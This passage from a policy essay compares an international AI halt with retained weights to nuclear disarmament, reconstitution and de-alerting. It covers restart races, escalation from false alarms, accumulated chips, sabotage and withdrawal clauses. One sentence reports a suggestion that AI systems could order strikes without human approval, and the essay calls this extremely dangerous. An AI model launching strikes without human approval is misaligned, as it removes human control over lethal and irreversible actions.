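*Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents* (Ford, 2010) traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, a 1946 US plan to put all dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. Because the authority could not have defended a plant against its host country, the planners wanted to spread the plants among the main powers. If one country seized the plants on its soil, the others could seize theirs and be no worse off. (Plan A does the reverse with chips, by putting each side's data centres within its rival's reach.) Herman Kahn, a US nuclear strategist, later argued that the ability to rearm quickly supports arms control because it makes breakout unprofitable.

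The writer Jonathan Schell based a plan for abolishing nuclear weapons on this idea in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make a bomb, so a country that rearmed would soon face rearmed rivals. His treaty would permit preparations for rebuilding and keep them at an agreed level of readiness. Ford quotes him as saying that "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint". Some peace activists were disappointed, and McFarlane (1984) complained in a review that the plan simply continued the policy of deterrence.

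In 1997 Michael Mazarr edited a book on a less drastic version, which he called virtual nuclear arsenals. States would keep warheads, missiles and guidance systems in separate pieces and could reassemble a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

US governments have adopted part of this. After the Cold War they cut the number of warheads in service but kept spares in storage, and in its 2010 review the Obama administration planned to replace some of the spares with factories that could make more. But the US still had a large arsenal in service, so the policy doesn't show whether factories alone would deter anyone.

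Schell's first premise, that the ability to rebuild survives disarmament, holds even more strongly for an AI halt in which the weights are kept. Such a halt is closer to Mazarr's disassembled warheads than to Schell's blueprints, because the weights, which are difficult to produce, already exist.

His other main premise, that rebuilding cancels the cheater's gain, applies poorly to AI. Unlike rebuilt arsenals, which can deter each other without being used, a restarted AI service is useful only while it runs. If the parties agreed to the halt because they thought these systems were dangerous to run or improve, restarting in response to a restart adds to the danger.

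### Races to rebuild

The best-known reply is from the economist Thomas Schelling, who thinks it is less useful to ask whether a country "has" the bomb than how many it could have ready by what date (*A world without nuclear weapons?*, 2009). He remarks that Switzerland doesn't really have an army, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. The restart times for 10%, 50% and 90% of a halted AI service are the kind of schedule he wanted.

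He then asks what disarmed powers would do if a major war broke out or seemed close. Each would have to assume the others were rebuilding their weapons, so it would start rebuilding too. The first to finish could bomb its rivals' factories, or threaten to do so unless they let its inspectors in. Former nuclear powers would therefore live with "hair-trigger mobilization plans", and every crisis would be a nuclear crisis.

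Schelling names Charles Glaser among the few who had openly questioned the goal of total disarmament. Glaser wrote the chapter "The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited" in *Rebuilding the NPT Consensus*, edited by Michael May (2008). Kahn had warned in 1960 that a few hidden bombs, which hardly matter when both sides have thousands, could be decisive when the other side has none.

Mazarr thought a rebuilding race would be fairly stable, because states were unlikely to plan on firing weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford is right to find this unconvincing, because whatever the official plans, the winner of the race would have a strong reason to strike unless the loser's ability to rebuild was safe from attack.

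How much of this applies to AI depends on what the halted model can do in the first few hours after a restart. A bomb can destroy a bomb factory, but a restarted model can disable a data centre only if it is good enough at cyberattacks. Both sides were running their models before the halt, and if neither could cripple the other then, restarting the same model a few hours earlier would probably give little advantage. The incentive to restart first would be much stronger if the model could disable the rival's power grid or computer networks, or if restarting was the first step towards training a better model.

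The political scientist Kenneth Waltz raised a different problem, which seems more serious for AI. An aggressor could seize a city before its victim had rebuilt any weapons, then count on the victim's reluctance to start a nuclear war to get it back. Similarly, a government could run a halted model for a week, steal what it can find in a rival's networks, switch the model off and offer to resume the halt. The injured side could restart in reply, but it would be the one ending the agreement, and it wouldn't get its secrets back. Better defences would help more than the ability to restart. Schell wanted the parties to keep defences against the small force a cheater could build in secret. In the same way, governments could spend an AI halt repairing the software flaws that a restarted model would look for.

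The threat to restart could also make violations harder to establish. David Kay, a former weapons inspector, argued that officials try hard to avoid finding a violation when the finding would force leaders into a terrible choice. For example, Allied inspectors ignored German violations of the Versailles treaty between the wars. The same might happen in an AI halt if finding a violation means that both countries switch everything back on.

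### Missiles off alert

The closest nuclear parallel to a powered-down data centre is a missile taken off alert, for instance by storing its warhead elsewhere. Bruce Blair and others have argued for taking missiles off alert because it gives leaders more time before they can launch on a false warning. Critics reply that in a crisis both sides would rush to put their missiles back on alert, and whoever finished first would be tempted to strike. They compare this to 1914, when Germany's war plan depended on striking before Russia had finished mobilising, so mobilising was almost the same as going to war.

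Blair answered that some forces would return to alert early in a crisis and act as "ballast", making the rest of the process calmer. Ford calls this an astonishing concession, because if alerted missiles have a calming effect, it is unclear why anyone should take them all off alert. This is a good objection to taking every missile off alert, but it doesn't apply if a few stay on. The parties to an AI halt could likewise each keep a small inspected service running, perhaps 100 of the example service's 10,000 replicas, so that neither had to fear having no service running if the other restarted.

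Schelling worries that an enemy could disable a missile stored apart from its warhead by hitting the missile, the warhead or the road between them. Inspectors' visits would also reveal where the warhead is stored. Halted AI has the same weakness in its hardware but not in its weights. A government can keep 50 copies of the weights in 50 vaults, but the 80,000 chips that run the service need power, cooling and network connections, and the register that inspectors use to count them would also serve as a list of targets. Spreading the chips over 20 sites would make them harder to destroy but would give inspectors more work.

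He also describes two conflicting views of what makes a crisis stable. One is that a country's preparations should be invisible, so that they don't alarm its enemy. The other is that preparations should be so visible that each side can tell when the other isn't making any. The second seems better for large AI services. If a site needs half a day to power up and gives off heat that satellites can detect, each government can check that the other has not begun. Governments would not have this reassurance if the servers were already on but idle.

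### How a rumour could restart both sides

Suppose a government believes with probability $p$ that its rival has restarted. If it restarts too, assume that both end up racing even if the rumour was false, because the rival will answer. If it waits, it gets $V_{\text{wait}}$ if the rumour is true and $V_{\text{pause}}$ if it is false. Restarting is then the better choice when

$$p > \frac{V_{\text{pause}}-V_{\text{race}}}{V_{\text{pause}}-V_{\text{wait}}}.$$

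With Gan's example payoffs, this threshold is $1.5/1.9$, or about 79%. In the earlier example, only one alarm in 250 (0.4%) is genuine, so a single alarm falls far short of the threshold.

This deterrent is risky because precautions look like a restart. Suppose countries A and B each see a 5% chance that the other is restarting, and A powers up some servers as a precaution. B's analysts think A is ten times as likely to do this if it is restarting as if it isn't, so their estimate rises to 34%, and B powers up some servers too. A sees this and powers up more. B's analysts apply the same ratio again, their estimate rises to 84%, and B restarts, although neither country had meant to cheat.

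B's analysts should recognise that A's second step was a reaction to B's, and give it less weight. They may not have time to do this if a restart takes 25 minutes, but if powering up takes 12 hours, the two leaders can talk first, perhaps over the new US-China incident channel.

A mistaken restart is easier to reverse than a missile launch, since both sides could switch off again the next day. This makes the mistake less harmful but also more tempting. If the payoff from restarting on a false rumour were 2.2 instead of 1.0, the threshold would fall from 79% to 43%.

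Glaser argues in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* that a build-up can be a state's best option if its situation requires one, even though it might provoke a war. The build-ups to worry about are those that don't fit the situation and leave the state less secure. By this standard, restarting after a confirmed violation could well be justified, but restarting on a rumour usually wouldn't be.

### Chips that pile up during a pause

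A collapse of the deal becomes more dangerous as chips accumulate. Forethought's July 2026 essay on Plan A compares these chips to dry tinder. As the essay describes it, the plan pauses software progress from about 2030, just short of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research and so produce still better systems. The number of chips keeps growing during the pause. If the deal then breaks down, according to the essay, the explosion goes much faster than it would have without a deal.

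The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times the compute makes the explosion about five times faster. With the compute growth given earlier, 100-fold by 2033 and 10,000-fold by 2040, the speed-ups are $5^2 = 25$ and $5^4 = 625$, which the essay rounds to about 600. The arithmetic is right, but the inputs are uncertain. The project gives a range for compute growth from 2034 to 2040, which implies a speed-up by 2040 of between about 240 and 1,600 times. The table shows how long an explosion would take with later chips if it would take a year with those of 2030.

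| Assumption | Deal collapses in 2033 | Deal collapses in 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the compute gives five times the speed | 15 days | 14 hours |
| Speed grows with the square root of compute, as in Gan's model | 37 days | 3.7 days |
| The five-times rule, but 5% of the year can't be shortened | 32 days | 19 days |

The last row accounts for the strongest objection to these figures, that some research steps need calendar time. If an experiment takes a week, more chips allow more experiments that week, but the next round still has to wait for the results. If this waiting takes up 5% of the original year, the explosion can't take less than 18 days, however many chips there are. Nobody knows the right percentage, and at 1% an explosion in 2040 would take about four days.

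Forethought concludes that detection may be too slow if it takes several days. That is clearly true if governments have only 14 hours. If they have 19 days, governments that needed a week or two to respond would have a chance, but only if they noticed almost at once. A shorter halt carries less of this risk. By the five-times rule, Gan's 16-fold growth over two years would make an explosion about seven times faster.

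A cheater could also gain from unused software advances. Under Plan A, companies publish their new methods, and an international body bans those it decides are too dangerous to use. A cheater could start using all the banned methods on the same day.

Destroying the cheater's data centres might also come too late. Forethought expects a cheater to keep copying its newest weights and research findings to other sites to prepare for the race to rebuild. Copies of the halted model are already safe elsewhere, so a strike has to come before the cheater has used that model to produce something better.

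The other side might not strike. Forethought puts the United States' share of world compute in 2040 at 35% and China's at 20%. After mutual destruction, only their cold-storage reserves, 80% and 8%, would be left. If the United States cheated and China carried out its threat, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to a tenth as much. China would also have to destroy US chip factories and robots to prevent a quick recovery, and would lose its own in return. Forethought suggests that AI systems could order the strikes without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but it would be extremely dangerous with frequent false alarms.

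Forethought is broadly sympathetic to Plan A but leans towards the opposite approach at first, which is to stop building chips and let software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that turned out badly, but few would agree to destroy chips they already had. The drawback is that software advances leak to secret projects more easily than hardware does. The case for capping chips seems even stronger for a halt with retained weights, because a cap keeps a sudden restart from becoming a much faster race than the one the parties stopped.

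### Sabotage, strikes and sanctions

A government could respond to cheating by sabotaging the cheater's AI project instead of restarting its own. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which a state that tries to dominate others through AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper argues that the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep deterrence stable, it recommends clearly communicated steps of escalation, data centres far from cities, and more openness about what happens inside them.

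The great advantage of sabotage over restarting is that the injured side doesn't have to run a system it considers dangerous. Sabotage also works well against a long training run, which occupies many chips for months and loses time whenever something breaks. It works less well against a restart. If strikes destroyed 99% of the example service, 100 replicas would still be running, and the weights would be safe in a vault. Cyberattacks also need preparation, and nobody can break into a server over a network while it is switched off.

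Any such threat needs an agreed sign that the other side has cheated. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence for a dangerous AI project might be a panel of experts who disagree. It adds that a government could destroy its rival's chips for unrelated reasons, for instance if its own economy depended less on chips. An agreed sign of cheating is easier to find where whole sites must be switched off than where permitted models run on the same chips.

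Sanctions are less likely to start a war, but in Iran's case it took years to agree on them and for them to take effect. They could make a violation more expensive to continue, but they wouldn't interrupt a restart that takes hours. Finke expects reputation to be the main reason to comply. It matters most if countries with advanced AI still gain from trading with countries without it, which he considers uncertain.

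### Four months' notice

A party can also announce that it is leaving. Many arms treaties allow withdrawal after a notice period, which is three months in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), six months in the 1991 START treaty and two years in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. For an agreement that limits training compute, Finke recommends four months.

His reasoning concerns a country that hasn't signed and used to be far behind, but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction time mentioned earlier is four months, so a member that gives four months' notice when construction starts is free to act at about the time the outsider can begin training. With a longer notice period, the members might still be bound while the outsider caught up. Four months' notice is fairly short for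 an international agreement, at the 28th percentile of the 86 that Finke cites. Without such an outsider, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

This argument doesn't apply to a halt on inference. An outsider that already has a copy of the weights could run a few replicas within a day, so by Finke's own logic the notice period would have to be very short. Notice is still useful between two rivals that can both restart in hours, because the side that receives it needs perhaps a day to get ready to match the other and can spend the remaining months trying to persuade the other not to leave. Notice also distinguishes a lawful exit from cheating, which should make a panicked response less likely.

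A notice period offers no protection against a government that intends to cheat, since that government won't give notice. A government that does give notice could still use the time to prepare. Four months might be enough to reopen a mothballed site, and 120 days of secret training would complete 83% of the 145-day example run. The agreement would have to forbid such work until the period ended, and inspectors would have to stay until the last day.

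North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT shows that a notice period may provide little protection. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it was leaving, then suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed to give only one more day of notice. Its technicians had already cut the seals at Yongbyon. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is stricter. It requires 12 months' notice and bars members from leaving while they are in an armed conflict. This would address the wartime race that Schelling feared, but no nuclear-armed state has signed the treaty.

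The parties could also agree in advance how a restart would work. In a 2012 Brookings paper, Michael O'Hanlon argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons needs clear rules for how major powers might rearm after a violation. Schelling briefly raises the possibility of a "rearmament agreement", under which all sides would build small arsenals and let the existing inspectors verify them. An AI halt agreement might similarly let each side run 1,000 replicas under inspection after a confirmed violation, while training stayed banned. That would give the injured side a response well short of a full race. But the cheater would have to let the inspectors back in, and it might agree to that only if it expected to do worse in the race.
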